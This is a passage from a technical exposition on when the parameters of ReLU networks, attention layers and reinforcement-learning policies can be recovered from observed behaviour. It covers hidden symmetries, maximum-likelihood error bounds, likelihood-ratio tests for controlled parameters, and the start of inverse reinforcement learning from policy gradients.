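A finite set of inputs can only underestimate the functional dimension, so the true shares may be higher. Still, depth clearly makes hidden symmetries more common. Widening the hidden layers raised the shares only when the input dimension grew too, and slightly lowered them when it stayed at five. These networks were untrained, so the experiment does not show how training changes the result.

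Even the maximum functional dimension does not guarantee identifiability up to permutation and rescaling, because a hidden symmetry can jump to a distant parameter vector. For example,

$$2\,[x]_+ - 2\,[x-1]_+ \;=\; 2 + 2\,[-x]_+ - 2\,[1-x]_+ \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Both sides are zero for negative $x$, rise to 2 at $x=1$ and stay there. Both have functional dimension 5, the maximum for this network. But no rescaling can turn $[x]_+$ into $[-x]_+$, since the first neuron is on for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. Reversing both neurons leaves the function unchanged because the slopes 2 and −2 cancel. With slopes 3 and −2, as in the earlier example, reversing both would leave a linear term that the network cannot produce. Grillo and Montúfar point out that a similar cancellation explains an example by Ramakrishnan, in which a reconstruction method fails to determine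 the orientation of the neurons in the last hidden layer.

### Which ReLU architectures have identifiable parameters

Until 2026, proofs that an architecture has parameters without hidden symmetries required its layer widths to meet certain conditions. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that such parameters exist if no layer is wider than the one before it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved the same for networks where every layer is at least as wide as the input. A network with 4 inputs and hidden layers of 16, 3 and 16 neurons meets neither condition, because its first hidden layer is wider than the input and its second is narrower.

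Grillo and Montúfar's theorem from May 2026 removes both conditions. It requires at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer, and the output layer can have any width. The network must be fully connected, with a ReLU on every hidden neuron and none on the output, and the observer must know the network's output for every real-valued input. Under these assumptions, the architecture has a non-empty open set of parameters that the network's function determines up to permutation and positive rescaling.

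The proof uses activation boundaries, the sets of inputs at which a neuron turns on or off. With two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line. The boundary of a later neuron bends wherever it crosses that of an earlier one, because the earlier neuron changes the slope of the signal. The slope of the network's output also changes at these boundaries, unless a later layer hides them. Someone who knows the function can therefore find the visible boundaries and tell from the bends which of two crossing boundaries belongs to the earlier layer. If every boundary visibly crosses all boundaries of the next layer, a method by Rolnick and Kording recovers the weights layer by layer, except for the orientation of neurons in the last hidden layer. A generic condition that excludes cancellations determines that orientation.

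For each architecture, Grillo and Montúfar construct a network that meets these requirements. The boundaries in each layer are nearly parallel within a chosen region, and each boundary of the next layer cuts across all of them. At least one neuron per layer is always on in this region, so each layer passes on the effects of the layers before it. These properties survive sufficiently small changes to the weights, so they hold on an open set of weights.

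Rolnick and Kording's method only shows that no other parameters *with the same kind of crossings* compute the function. Grillo and Montúfar therefore also show that any other generic parameters that compute the same function must have such crossings. They then show that the non-generic parameters produce a set of functions of lower dimension, so most functions in the constructed family cannot be computed by non-generic parameters. Phuong and Lampert had ruled out only generic alternatives.

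In the title of Grillo and Montúfar's work, "most" refers to architectures. They list how much of parameter space is identifiable as an open question. They also prove that an architecture can have a second open set of parameters that are not identifiable even though no neuron is superfluous. This happens if there are at least two hidden layers, at least two outputs and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. If two neurons in that layer are always on, they act as a linear block that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and then by a matrix $V$. For any invertible 2×2 matrix $M$ close to the identity, replacing $V$ with $VM^{-1}$ and $W$ with $MW$ leaves the product $VW$ unchanged. Two of the four dimensions of $M$ are ordinary rescalings, and the other two are hidden symmetries. Removing superfluous neurons is therefore not enough to make the remaining weights identifiable.

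The theorem does not cover layers with a single neuron. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable parameters.

### Counting the dimensions of a small policy network

A policy network for balancing a pole on a cart could have 4 inputs (the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed), two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 2 outputs, one score for each action. The first hidden layer has $4\times16+16 = 80$ parameters, the second has $16\times16+16 = 272$ and the output layer has $16\times2+2 = 34$, for a total of 386.

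Softmax depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so the observer effectively sees a single-output network with 369 parameters. Each of the 32 hidden neurons can be rescaled without changing the policy, which removes 32 dimensions and leaves 337. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem implies that all 337 are visible for an open set of parameters. The other 49 directions in the original two-output network's parameter space are invisible even to an observer who knows the policy at every possible input. A trained network may have fewer than 337 visible dimensions. For example, if one neuron in the second hidden layer is always off, its 16 incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight no longer matter. One of these 18 directions was already invisible because of rescaling, so 320 visible dimensions remain.

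If the agent visits $k$ states, the rank is at most $k(|A|-1)$, which is a stricter limit when $k$ is small. With two actions, each state provides only one number, so a rank of 337 requires at least 337 different states.

On a grid of 25 cells with 4 actions, the rank can't exceed $25\times3 = 75$. If the policy is a network with 10,000 parameters, at least 9,925 directions are invisible. Rescalings and shifts of the output scores account for only a few hundred of these in a typical network of this size with two hidden layers. Most of the others change how the network would respond to inputs other than the 25 cells. If the agent visits only 8 cells, at most 24 directions are visible.

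It therefore matters little to an observer of a finite environment whether the architecture is identifiable in Grillo and Montúfar's sense. Any large network has far more parameters than the environment can constrain, so a very large family of networks would have the same occupancy measure.

### Which activation boundaries the agent must cross

With continuous states, an agent can visit infinitely many of them, so the number of visited states no longer limits the rank. Whether the parameters can be recovered then depends on which activation boundaries lie inside the visited region.

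The earlier example $f(x) = 3\,[x]_+ - 2\,[x-1]_+$ has boundaries at 0 and 1. The table shows what an observer learns from three ranges of visited states.

| Visited states | Score $f(x)$ in this range | Visible dimensions out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | $3x$ | 2 |
| 0.2 to 1.5 | $3x$, then $x+2$ | 4 |
| −1 to 1.5 | 0, then $3x$, then $x+2$ | 5 |

In the first range, the observer sees one straight line and can determine only its slope and intercept. The second neuron is always off there, so its weights could be any values that keep it off. The first neuron is always on, so the observer can't separate its bias from the output bias. A range that crosses the boundary at 1 also reveals where the second neuron turns on and how much it changes the slope. If the range crosses the boundary at 0 as well, the observer can determine all five dimensions that remain after the two rescalings.

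In a deeper network, every hidden neuron should therefore switch on or off somewhere in the visited region. Rolnick and Kording's method also requires the region to contain points where each neuron's switching boundary crosses those of the next layer. An agent that moves along a single path may cross every boundary and still miss almost all of these intersections, because two boundaries in a plane usually meet only at isolated points.

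Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a sufficient condition for identifying a network's parameters from its function on only part of the input space. If the network and the observed region meet this condition, any network of the same architecture that agrees with it on that region has the same parameters, up to permutation and positive rescaling, and therefore agrees with it everywhere. An observer can then predict what the agent would do in states it has never visited, which is impossible for a tabular policy. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also cite Stock and Gribonval's necessary and sufficient condition for a finite set of inputs to identify a ReLU network locally, up to rescaling. But an agent does not choose its states to identify its network, so the states it visits may not satisfy the condition.

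Exact agreement is a strong assumption. Networks with nearly the same behaviour can have very different parameters, even if both are identifiable. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe a sequence of networks whose outputs approach zero everywhere, while the parameters needed to produce those outputs grow without limit. Their counterexample works for every commonly used activation function and any architecture with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. The zero function does not need large weights, so small errors in an observer's knowledge of the policy could lead to enormous errors in the recovered parameters.

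### Symmetries of attention

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a vector to each. Its attention heads pass information between tokens. For two token vectors $x_a$ and $x_b$ with $d$ entries, a head calculates the score

$$x_a^{\mathsf T}\,QK^{\mathsf T}\,x_b,$$

where the query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$ each have $d$ rows and $k$ columns. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses them to average the token vectors, which it also multiplies by a value matrix and an output matrix.

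The scores depend only on the product $QK^{\mathsf T}$. For any invertible $k\times k$ matrix $G$, replacing $Q$ with $QG$ and $K$ with $K(G^{-1})^{\mathsf T}$ leaves this product unchanged. If $k$ is one, this means multiplying $Q$ by a number and dividing $K$ by it, much like rescaling a ReLU neuron. With more columns, $G$ can also mix them. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) works through the same algebra for a linear network with two 2×2 factors. The factors have eight parameters, but their product has four entries. The four directions that leave the product unchanged are stretching the first column, stretching the second, rotating the two columns, and mixing them so that one diagonal direction stretches while the other shrinks.

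In general, a head has $k^2$ invisible query-key directions if $Q$ and $K$ have full column rank and behaviour determines their product. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More et al., 2026) shows this for a model that applies attention to the nodes of a graph and trains only these two matrices, and confirms that the directions lie in the null space of the Fisher information matrix. The value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry, which adds at most $k^2$ more directions. For a head with $k = 128$ in a model with $d = 4096$, the two symmetries together make up to 32,768 directions invisible, about 1.6 per cent of the head's two million parameters.

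The architecture can restrict these symmetries. Many language models insert a rotation between $Q$ and $K^{\mathsf T}$ that depends on the positions of the two tokens, and $G$ must then commute with all of these rotations. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix, so all heads in the group must use the same $G$.

Grillo and Montúfar credit Tran and colleagues with starting in 2025 to classify the symmetries of transformers. In September 2026, Nguyen and Montúfar gave conditions under which a complete list of symmetries for single layers extends to a network that stacks them, and applied the theory to multi-head and grouped-query attention. Such a list shows what an observer can't recover. To show that the observer can recover everything else, one has to prove that the function determines it.

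### Deep attention in principle and in practice

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves such a result for a simplified transformer. The network consists only of single-head attention layers, and every token can attend to every other. It has no skip connections, which would add a layer's input to its output. The observer may use any real-valued vectors as tokens.

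Since the value matrices of successive layers multiply each other, Konda combines them into a single matrix $L$. Each layer also has an effective score matrix $M_i$, which expresses its scores in terms of the original inputs. With softmax attention, the function determines $L$ and every $M_i$ exactly if $L$ is not zero and each $M_i$ except the last has a nonzero symmetric part. These conditions fail only on a set of measure zero, so the result is generic, unlike the theorem for ReLU networks. This result settles part of a conjecture by Henry, Marchetti and Kohn. The function does not determine the individual query, key and value matrices.

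The proof starts with inputs whose tokens are all the same vector $m$. Every layer then averages identical vectors, so the output is simply $Lm$, which reveals $L$. Next, let there be two tokens, $m+\varepsilon z$ and $m-\varepsilon z$, with a small $\varepsilon$. After one softmax layer with score matrix $M$, and leaving $L$ aside, their average and half their difference are approximately

$$m + \varepsilon^2\,(m^{\mathsf T}Mz)\,z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon^3\,(z^{\mathsf T}Mz)\,z.$$

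The first layer's score matrix affects the average at order $\varepsilon^2$. The tokens also move much closer together, so the second layer receives tokens that differ by about $\varepsilon^3$ and changes the average only at order $\varepsilon^6$. The third layer changes it at order $\varepsilon^{18}$. An observer can recover the first layer's scores, subtract that layer's exact effect, recover the second layer's scores, and so on.

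This procedure requires extreme precision. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and coefficients of ordinary size, the third layer's first contribution is about $10^{-18}$, smaller than a computer's usual rounding error. Larger differences between tokens would help, but Konda shows that the output for a fixed set of ordinary inputs can also respond very little to changes in the query and key matrices if those matrices are small. When all of them shrink in proportion to a number $t$, the output's sensitivity to the entries of the first layer's matrices shrinks like $t$, to the second layer's like $t^5$, and to the third layer's like $t^{17}$.

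In one test, Konda used a three-layer network with 96 parameters and 44 exactly invisible directions, so the true rank of its Jacobian is 52. Standard double-precision arithmetic, with a common cutoff for treating small values as zero, gave a rank of 40. A calculation with 120 digits found the missing 12 directions. Someone who ran the usual rank test on this network would wrongly conclude that these 12 directions were symmetries.

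Konda also tried to recover one weight in the last layer of a network when all the other weights were known. When the noise in the output had a standard deviation of $1.57\times10^{-10}$, the typical error was 0.5 per cent. With a thousand times more noise, which is still less than one part in a million, the error was 131 per cent.

If a layer makes all tokens identical, the score matrices of all later layers have no effect on the output, so they cannot be recovered from it. This happens, for example, when the first layer's score matrix is zero, because every token then gets the same average. Konda's experiments use parameters close to this kind of collapse, and it is not known how often trained networks come close to it. Skip connections can counteract collapse, so the problem may be less severe in a full transformer.

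### What the theorems leave out in language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The starting distribution is the distribution of prompts, and each action adds a token to the text. If the model samples from its full softmax distribution, every continuation of a possible prompt is a visited state, though most are too rare to ever appear in a sample.

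The number of states does not rule out recovering a language model's weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each state provides up to 99,999 independent probabilities. The weights before the output layer affect these probabilities only through the final vector, which might have 4,096 entries, so each state gives at most 4,096 constraints on those weights. Determining ten billion of them would therefore require at least about 2.4 million different texts, depending slightly on the symmetries, and language models produce far more text than that.

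But having enough equations is only a necessary condition, and neither Konda's theorem nor Grillo and Montúfar's shows that it is sufficient for a full language model. Konda's theorem does not cover several heads per layer, skip connections, normalisation layers, the feed-forward blocks between attention layers, or the causal mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem applies to a single feed-forward block that uses ReLU, but many language models use other activation functions. It also assumes that an observer sees the block's output for every possible input, whereas in a transformer both the input and the output pass through other layers.

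Konda's proof moves token vectors apart by arbitrarily small amounts, which is impossible with text prompts because they can contain only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vectors for those tokens are also unknown parameters. The query algorithms for attention that Konda cites rely on real-valued token vectors too. Even a theorem for the complete architecture would therefore have to show that the available tokens provide enough variety to recover the parameters.

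The attention symmetries, by contrast, also hold in full language models, though position encodings and shared keys restrict them. They change only how a head factors its matrices and leave its output unchanged for every prompt. A language model's weights are therefore identifiable at best up to these symmetries.

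## Estimating the parameters from finite data

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the occupancy measure exactly. A real observer has only a finite record of states and actions, which may not be enough to estimate the parameters even when they are identifiable in principle.

### Maximum likelihood

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. For $n$ recorded pairs, the estimate $\hat\theta$ maximises

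$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The method takes the states as given, so the observer doesn't need the transition probabilities.

Take the two-state machine with policy features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. It has as many parameters as states, so the fitted switching probabilities are simply the observed fractions, and their log-odds give $\hat\theta$ as before. In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimate is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix divided by $n$. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ of the pairs come from states 1 and 2, this gives

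$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_1) \approx \frac{1}{n_1\,p_1(1-p_1)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_2) \approx \frac{1}{n_1\,p_1(1-p_1)} + \frac{1}{n_2\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose the observer has 10,000 pairs. If both switching probabilities are 0.5, about 2,500 pairs come from state 2, and the standard errors are about 0.023 for $\theta_1$ and 0.046 for $\theta_2$. If $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, only about 66 pairs come from state 2, and the standard errors rise to about 0.10 and 0.27. Estimating $\theta_2$ as precisely as in the first case would take about 330,000 pairs. An observer who knows the transition probabilities can also use the state frequencies, but this lowers the errors only to about 0.08 and 0.24.

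The parameters of both agents are identifiable, and so are those of an agent with $p_1 = 0.0001$. But about half of all samples of 10,000 pairs from that agent would contain no visit to state 2, and therefore no information about $\theta_2$. Identifiability guarantees that the error goes to zero as the amount of data grows, but the error can still be large for any amount the observer could collect.

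### A bound for finite samples

The formula for the standard errors is an approximation for large $n$. Metelli and colleagues prove a bound that holds for finite samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\sigma}{\hat\lambda_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. The 2019 preprint and the 2022 journal version give the same constants. Halving the bound takes four times as much data.

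The proof begins at the maximum of the likelihood, where the gradient is zero, so the average sufficient statistic under the fitted policy equals the average in the data. The fitted and true policies therefore differ in this average only by sampling noise, which exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{(2d/n)\log(2d/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. A difference in parameters changes the average by at least $\hat\lambda_{\min}$ times the length of that difference, so the parameter error is at most the noise divided by $\hat\lambda_{\min}$.

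The theorem assumes that the agent's policy belongs to a known exponential family with scores linear in the parameters, and that different parameters give different policies. It also assumes that the sufficient statistic, minus its mean in each state, has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Bounded features ensure this. If no feature vector is longer than $\Phi$, one can take $\sigma = 2\Phi$ for softmax policies and $\sigma = \Phi/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$ for Gaussian policies with covariance $\Sigma$. (The main text of the preprint has these two values the wrong way round.)

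The strongest assumption is that $\hat\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, where $\hat\lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest value, over all allowed $\theta$, of the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher matrix, which averages over the sampled states. As with Fisher non-degeneracy, Gaussian policies with fixed covariance can satisfy this assumption, but softmax policies with unrestricted parameters cannot, so their bound is infinite. However, the proof uses the eigenvalue only on the line segment between the true and estimated parameters, so the result still holds if both lie in a known bounded set.

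Even then, the bound is very loose. For the two-state machine with both probabilities at 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is at most about 0.044 and $\sigma$ is $2\sqrt2$. With 10,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is at least 2.7, while the typical error is about 0.05. One reason is that the bound grows like $1/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ shrinks, whereas the large-sample error in the worst direction is $1/\sqrt{n\lambda}$. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than for calculating it.

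### Correlated trajectories

The theorem also assumes that the pairs are independent, but real recordings are trajectories, in which each state depends on the previous state and action. Metelli and colleagues note that their results extend to trajectories whose dependence on the past decays exponentially fast, using a standard technique that splits the data into blocks.

A memoryless agent draws each action afresh given the current state, so the likelihood of the recorded actions, given the states, is the same product whether or not the states are correlated. But correlation can make the coverage of states uneven. If an agent stays in each region for thousands of steps, a recording of 10,000 steps may include one region and miss another.

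*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) constructs confidence sets that allow each input to depend on everything that came before. The models it covers include linear Gaussian policies and softmax policies with two actions. The set contains every $\theta$ whose likelihood is at least $e^{-\beta_n}$ times the maximum. In several important cases, a $\beta_n$ of order $d\log n + \log(1/\delta)$ is enough to keep the probability that the true parameters ever fall outside the set at or below $\delta$. The observer can therefore check the set after every step and stop at any time.

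The argument uses a hypothetical forecaster that predicts each action from past data alone. The ratio of the forecaster's likelihood to that of the true parameters starts at one and does not increase in expectation, so the probability that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Some forecasters predict almost as well as the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the best choice of parameters in hindsight. The log-likelihood of the true parameters is therefore unlikely to be far below that of the estimate.

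These sets also show when the data don't identify a parameter. The likelihood is constant along any direction that doesn't affect behaviour in the recorded states, so the set is unbounded in that direction.

### Nearly deterministic policies

When an agent rarely varies its actions, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. In 100 pairs from the agent with $p_1 = 0.01$, the chance that it never switches in state 1 is more than one in three. If it never switches, the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta_1$ goes to minus infinity. With more features, the estimate also fails to exist whenever some parameter vector gives every recorded action the highest score in its state, as in Geyer's example from logistic regression.

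Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, work out how much data prevents this for two actions and normally distributed features. Let $B$ be the length of $\theta$, so that a large $B$ means a nearly deterministic policy. Up to constants, the estimate exists with high probability if and only if $n$ is at least $B$ times $d$. Their bounds on the errors in the direction and the length of $\theta$ are then proportional to

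$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{Bn}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{B^3 d}{n}}.$$

If $B$ quadruples, the bound on the direction error halves and the bound on the length error grows eightfold. Greedy agents show the same pattern in extreme form, since their behavior can reveal the direction of $\theta$ but never its length.

The bound on the loss in predicting actions, by contrast, is proportional to $d/n$ and doesn't depend on $B$. A nearly deterministic agent is therefore no harder to predict, even though the length of its parameter vector is harder to estimate. Guarantees for imitation likewise concern behaviour. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that maximum likelihood can imitate a deterministic expert with an amount of data that doesn't depend on the length of each run, but the result doesn't bound the parameter error.

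Normally distributed features are a favourable case because some states always lie near the boundary where both actions are about equally likely, and those states provide most of the information about $\theta$. A finite environment may have no such states. If the score is 10 in both states of the two-state machine, each recorded pair provides a Fisher information of only roughly $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, about its state's score. Chardon and colleagues confirm that an exponential dependence on $B$ is unavoidable if one assumes only that the features have light tails.

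One remedy is to limit the length of the estimate in advance. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) builds its confidence sets around such an estimate, which exists even when the likelihood has no maximum. The estimated length then depends partly on the chosen limit.

### Testing which parameters an agent controls

Sometimes the observer wants to know only which parameters an agent uses. A robot without a sensor, for example, behaves like one whose weights for that sensor are all zero. Metelli and colleagues therefore treat an agent's limitations as parameters fixed at zero, and try to identify which parameters the agent controls.

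An estimate is almost never exactly zero, even when the true parameter is, so each parameter needs a statistical test. A likelihood-ratio test compares two fits of the policy, one with all parameters and one with the tested parameter set to zero. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two maximum log-likelihoods. If the parameter really is zero, Wilks's theorem implies that in large samples the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The simplified rule counts the parameter as one the agent controls if the statistic exceeds the $1-\delta/d$ quantile of that distribution. Dividing $\delta$ by $d$ keeps the probability of wrongly including any parameter at or below $\delta$ in large samples.

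Suppose the agent on the two-state machine has $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, so $\theta_2$ is 0.405. With $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold is 7.88. The test detects $\theta_2$ about 3 per cent of the time with 100 pairs, about 45 per cent with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

The simplified rule needs only $d$ tests, but when two parameters are interchangeable, it leaves out both. The combinatorial rule avoids this error by testing all $2^d$ subsets of the parameters. It keeps a subset if its parameters can explain the data but could not do so with any one of them removed. For an agent that switches with probability $\sigma(\theta_1+\theta_2)$ in both states, the rule would return two answers, $\theta_1$ alone and $\theta_2$ alone. With 20 parameters, however, it needs more than a million tests. The published threshold for this rule also appears to use the wrong number of degrees of freedom.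 It uses the number of parameters in the subset, whereas Wilks's theorem requires the number of parameters set to zero.

The chi-square threshold is unreliable unless there are far fewer parameters than observations. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) simulated 4,000 coin tosses with 1,200 irrelevant features, tested each feature, and got p-values that were far too small. They prove that the statistic here follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by a factor, which is about 1.5 when there are 0.3 parameters per observation. At that ratio, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent would wrongly include about 11 per cent of irrelevant parameters, and one with a nominal rate of 0.1 per cent would include about 0.7 per cent. With more than half as many parameters as observations, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite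 even though the features are irrelevant.

### Changing the environment

A parameter may be zero because the agent can't change it or because zero is its best value. If an agent only has to reach the right edge of a grid, it has no use for its vertical position, even if it can observe it. No amount of data from this environment can show whether the agent observes its vertical position. Both coordinates matter if the goal is the upper right corner instead.

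Metelli and colleagues therefore let a supervisor change the environment and have the agent adapt its policy. *Configurable Environments in Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2022) compares the supervisor to a teacher, who has to find out what a student can do before choosing a teaching style.

The ideal environment is the one where setting the tested parameters to zero reduces the expected log-likelihood the most. Finding it would require knowing how the agent will behave in environments where nobody has observed it. Metelli and colleagues approximate this behavior by assuming that the agent adapts with a single policy-gradient step. They prove that the reduction is then at least $\tfrac12\lambda_{\min}\alpha^2$ times the squared length of the gradient for the tested parameters, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The supervisor should therefore choose an environment where the agent could gain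 a lot of reward by changing these parameters. To estimate the gradient there, the supervisor reweights trajectories from the original environment and penalizes environments that differ too much from it.

This method requires an agent that is still learning. With a fixed agent, changing the environment can produce more informative data. If half the runs of the two-state machine start in state 2, the standard error of $\theta_2$ for the agent with $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.5$ falls from 0.27 to 0.13. The standard error of $\theta_1$ rises from 0.10 to 0.12, because fewer pairs come from state 1.

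### Experiments with the identification rules

Metelli and colleagues tested the simplified rule on the 5×5 grid described earlier, where each move has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. In each of 25 runs, the agent controlled a random subset of the parameters. The supervisor could change the distribution of starting positions and goals, up to three times per feature. The share of parameters that the rule wrongly included stayed almost constant as the number of episodes grew, as expected with a fixed error rate. The share it missed fell, and fell faster when the supervisor changed the environment.

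For example, in one run the agent at first usually started at the bottom left and the goal was usually at the bottom right, so the rule detected only features for the agent's column. After the supervisor spread the starting positions and goals across the grid, the rule eventually found the correct set of features.

The table compares how well the observer recovered the expert's parameters and policy in the same environment using four methods: plain maximum likelihood; ridge, which penalises the squares of the parameters; lasso, which penalises their absolute values; and maximum likelihood restricted to the parameters that the rule had selected. It gives the average length of the parameter error and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ.

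| Method | Parameter error, 10 episodes | Parameter error, 3,000 episodes | Divergence × 1,000, 10 episodes | Divergence × 1,000, 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 13.6 | 6.0 | 0.200 | 0.036 |
| Ridge (penalty 0.001) | 11.8 | 5.4 | 0.157 | 0.032 |
| Lasso (penalty 0.001) | 12.6 | 5.3 | 0.174 | 0.030 |
| Identification rule | 12.9 | 4.8 | 0.226 | 0.033 |
| Rule with changed environments | 11.3 | 5.2 | 0.086 | 0.011 |
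| Controlled parameters known | 10.8 | 4.7 | 0.141 | 0.031 |

Changing the environment clearly brought the recovered policy's action probabilities closer to the expert's, but it had little effect on the final parameter error. It also left a larger difference in average features between the recovered policy and the expert's than plain maximum likelihood did (1.66 against 0.71 with 3,000 episodes).

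The parameter errors also fell much more slowly than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate that theory predicts. With 300 times as many episodes, the error should have shrunk by a factor of 17, but with plain maximum likelihood it shrank by a factor of only 2.2. Sampling noise therefore can't fully explain the errors. The expert's policy was close to optimal, so it may have been nearly deterministic in many states. The fitting algorithm also stopped after at most 1,000 steps, possibly before it reached the maximum.

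In the minigolf experiment, the supervisor chose the length of the putter. The best length was 5 for an agent that observed both the distance to the hole and the friction of the green, and 11.5 for a second agent that observed only the distance. When the supervisor used the simplified rule to identify which features the second agent observed and chose the putter accordingly, the agent performed about as well as with the ideal putter. It did notably worse with a putter of length 5. These results are averages over 100 runs.

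The driving experiment used a policy whose parameters are not identifiable, a neural network with eight hidden neurons that controlled the steering and acceleration of a simulated car. The five possible inputs were the car's speed and the readings from four sensors that measured the distance to the edge of the road, but the agent had only the speed and two of the sensor readings. The combinatorial rule tested all 32 subsets of the inputs, while the simplified rule tested each input separately. Over 100 runs, the simplified rule did better with few episodes, but the combinatorial rule overtook it with more episodes and approached a perfect score.

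Metelli and colleagues attribute this to the network's many equivalent parameter vectors. But swapping hidden neurons does not exchange one sensor for another, so overlap between the sensors' readings may also have contributed. The chi-square threshold is also doubtful here. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that a logistic model with one input has an invertible Fisher matrix whenever that input varies, while the corresponding one-layer network's matrix is singular for a wide range of parameters. *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008) points out that the classical large-sample theory fails in this case. The combinatorial rule's success is encouraging, but Wilks's theorem does not explain it.

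### When the policy class is wrong

If no parameter vector reproduces the agent's policy, maximum likelihood converges to the one that predicts the agent's actions best on average over the visited states. The estimate then depends on the environment as well as the agent.

For example, suppose the agent on the two-state machine has $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, but the observer assumes that it switches with the same probability $\sigma(\theta)$ in both states. The estimate converges to 0.095, the log-odds of the overall share of switches. If half the runs start in state 2, it converges to 0.191, although the agent hasn't changed. If the estimate for the same agent shifts between environments by more than sampling error can explain, the assumed policy class is wrong.

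When the model is wrong, the inverse Fisher matrix doesn't give correct standard errors either. Chardon and colleagues also show that a given level of confidence can then require more data, especially if $B$ is large.

Maximum likelihood is sensitive to a wrong policy class because the negative logarithm has no upper limit. If the assumed class gives an action almost no probability, a few occurrences of that action can dominate the fit. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the ρ-estimator, which replaces the logarithm with a bounded function. It tolerates a wrong class almost as well as any method can, but it is computationally inefficient. Its guarantee covers the imitated behaviour rather than the parameters, since true parameters have no clear meaning if the agent lies outside the class.

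### What regularisation adds

Ridge and lasso always return finite parameters, even if the Fisher matrix is singular. When the matrix is singular, the likelihood is constant along some directions, so the penalty alone determines where the estimate lies along them. With plenty of data and a very small penalty, ridge returns the shortest vector in the equivalence class.

In the earlier machine, with features $(1,0,0)$ in state 1 and $(1,1,2)$ in state 2, an agent with $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.6$ must have $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2+2\theta_3 = 0.405$. Ridge gives approximately $(0, 0.081, 0.162)$ and lasso $(0, 0, 0.203)$. Gradient ascent on the unpenalised likelihood, started at zero, ends at the same point as ridge because the gradient never has a component in an invisible direction. If the agent's actual parameters are $(0, 2.405, -1)$, the agent would switch with probability 0.92 in an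 unvisited state with features $(1,1,0)$. Ridge predicts 0.52 and lasso 0.50, and more data from the two visited states would not correct either prediction.

If the Fisher matrix is invertible but has small eigenvalues, a penalty can reduce the error by limiting the effect of noise. In the grid experiment, a ridge penalty of 0.001 lowered the parameter error from 9.6 to 6.4 with 300 episodes. A penalty of 0.01 was too strong for larger samples, and raised the error from 6.0 to 8.2 with 3,000 episodes.

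For a ReLU network, a small ridge penalty removes the freedom to rescale neurons. Among the rescaled versions, the penalty is smallest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, so a neuron that computes $3\,[x]_+$ gets an incoming and an outgoing weight of $\sqrt3$. The order of the neurons remains arbitrary. Developers often train with the same kind of penalty, so the target's own weights may be close to this balanced version. An observer who chooses the balanced version for this reason is making an assumption about how the network was trained, which the recorded behaviour cannot confirm.

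## Recovering the reward from policy gradients

An observer who has estimated a policy's parameters can then try to infer the reward it was trained to maximise, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, point out that a reward can be more useful than a copy of the policy, because the observer can also use it to predict what a retrained agent would do if the environment changed.

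Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $q$ known reward features, $r = \Psi\omega$. The policy gradient is then

$$\nabla R(\theta) = J_\theta\,\omega, \qquad J_\theta = D_\theta^{\mathsf T}\,\Psi,$$

where $J_\theta$ is the policy-gradient Jacobian introduced earlier. The observer can estimate $J_\theta$ from the agent's runs and the fitted policy, and wants to find $\omega$.

### Trained agents and the null space

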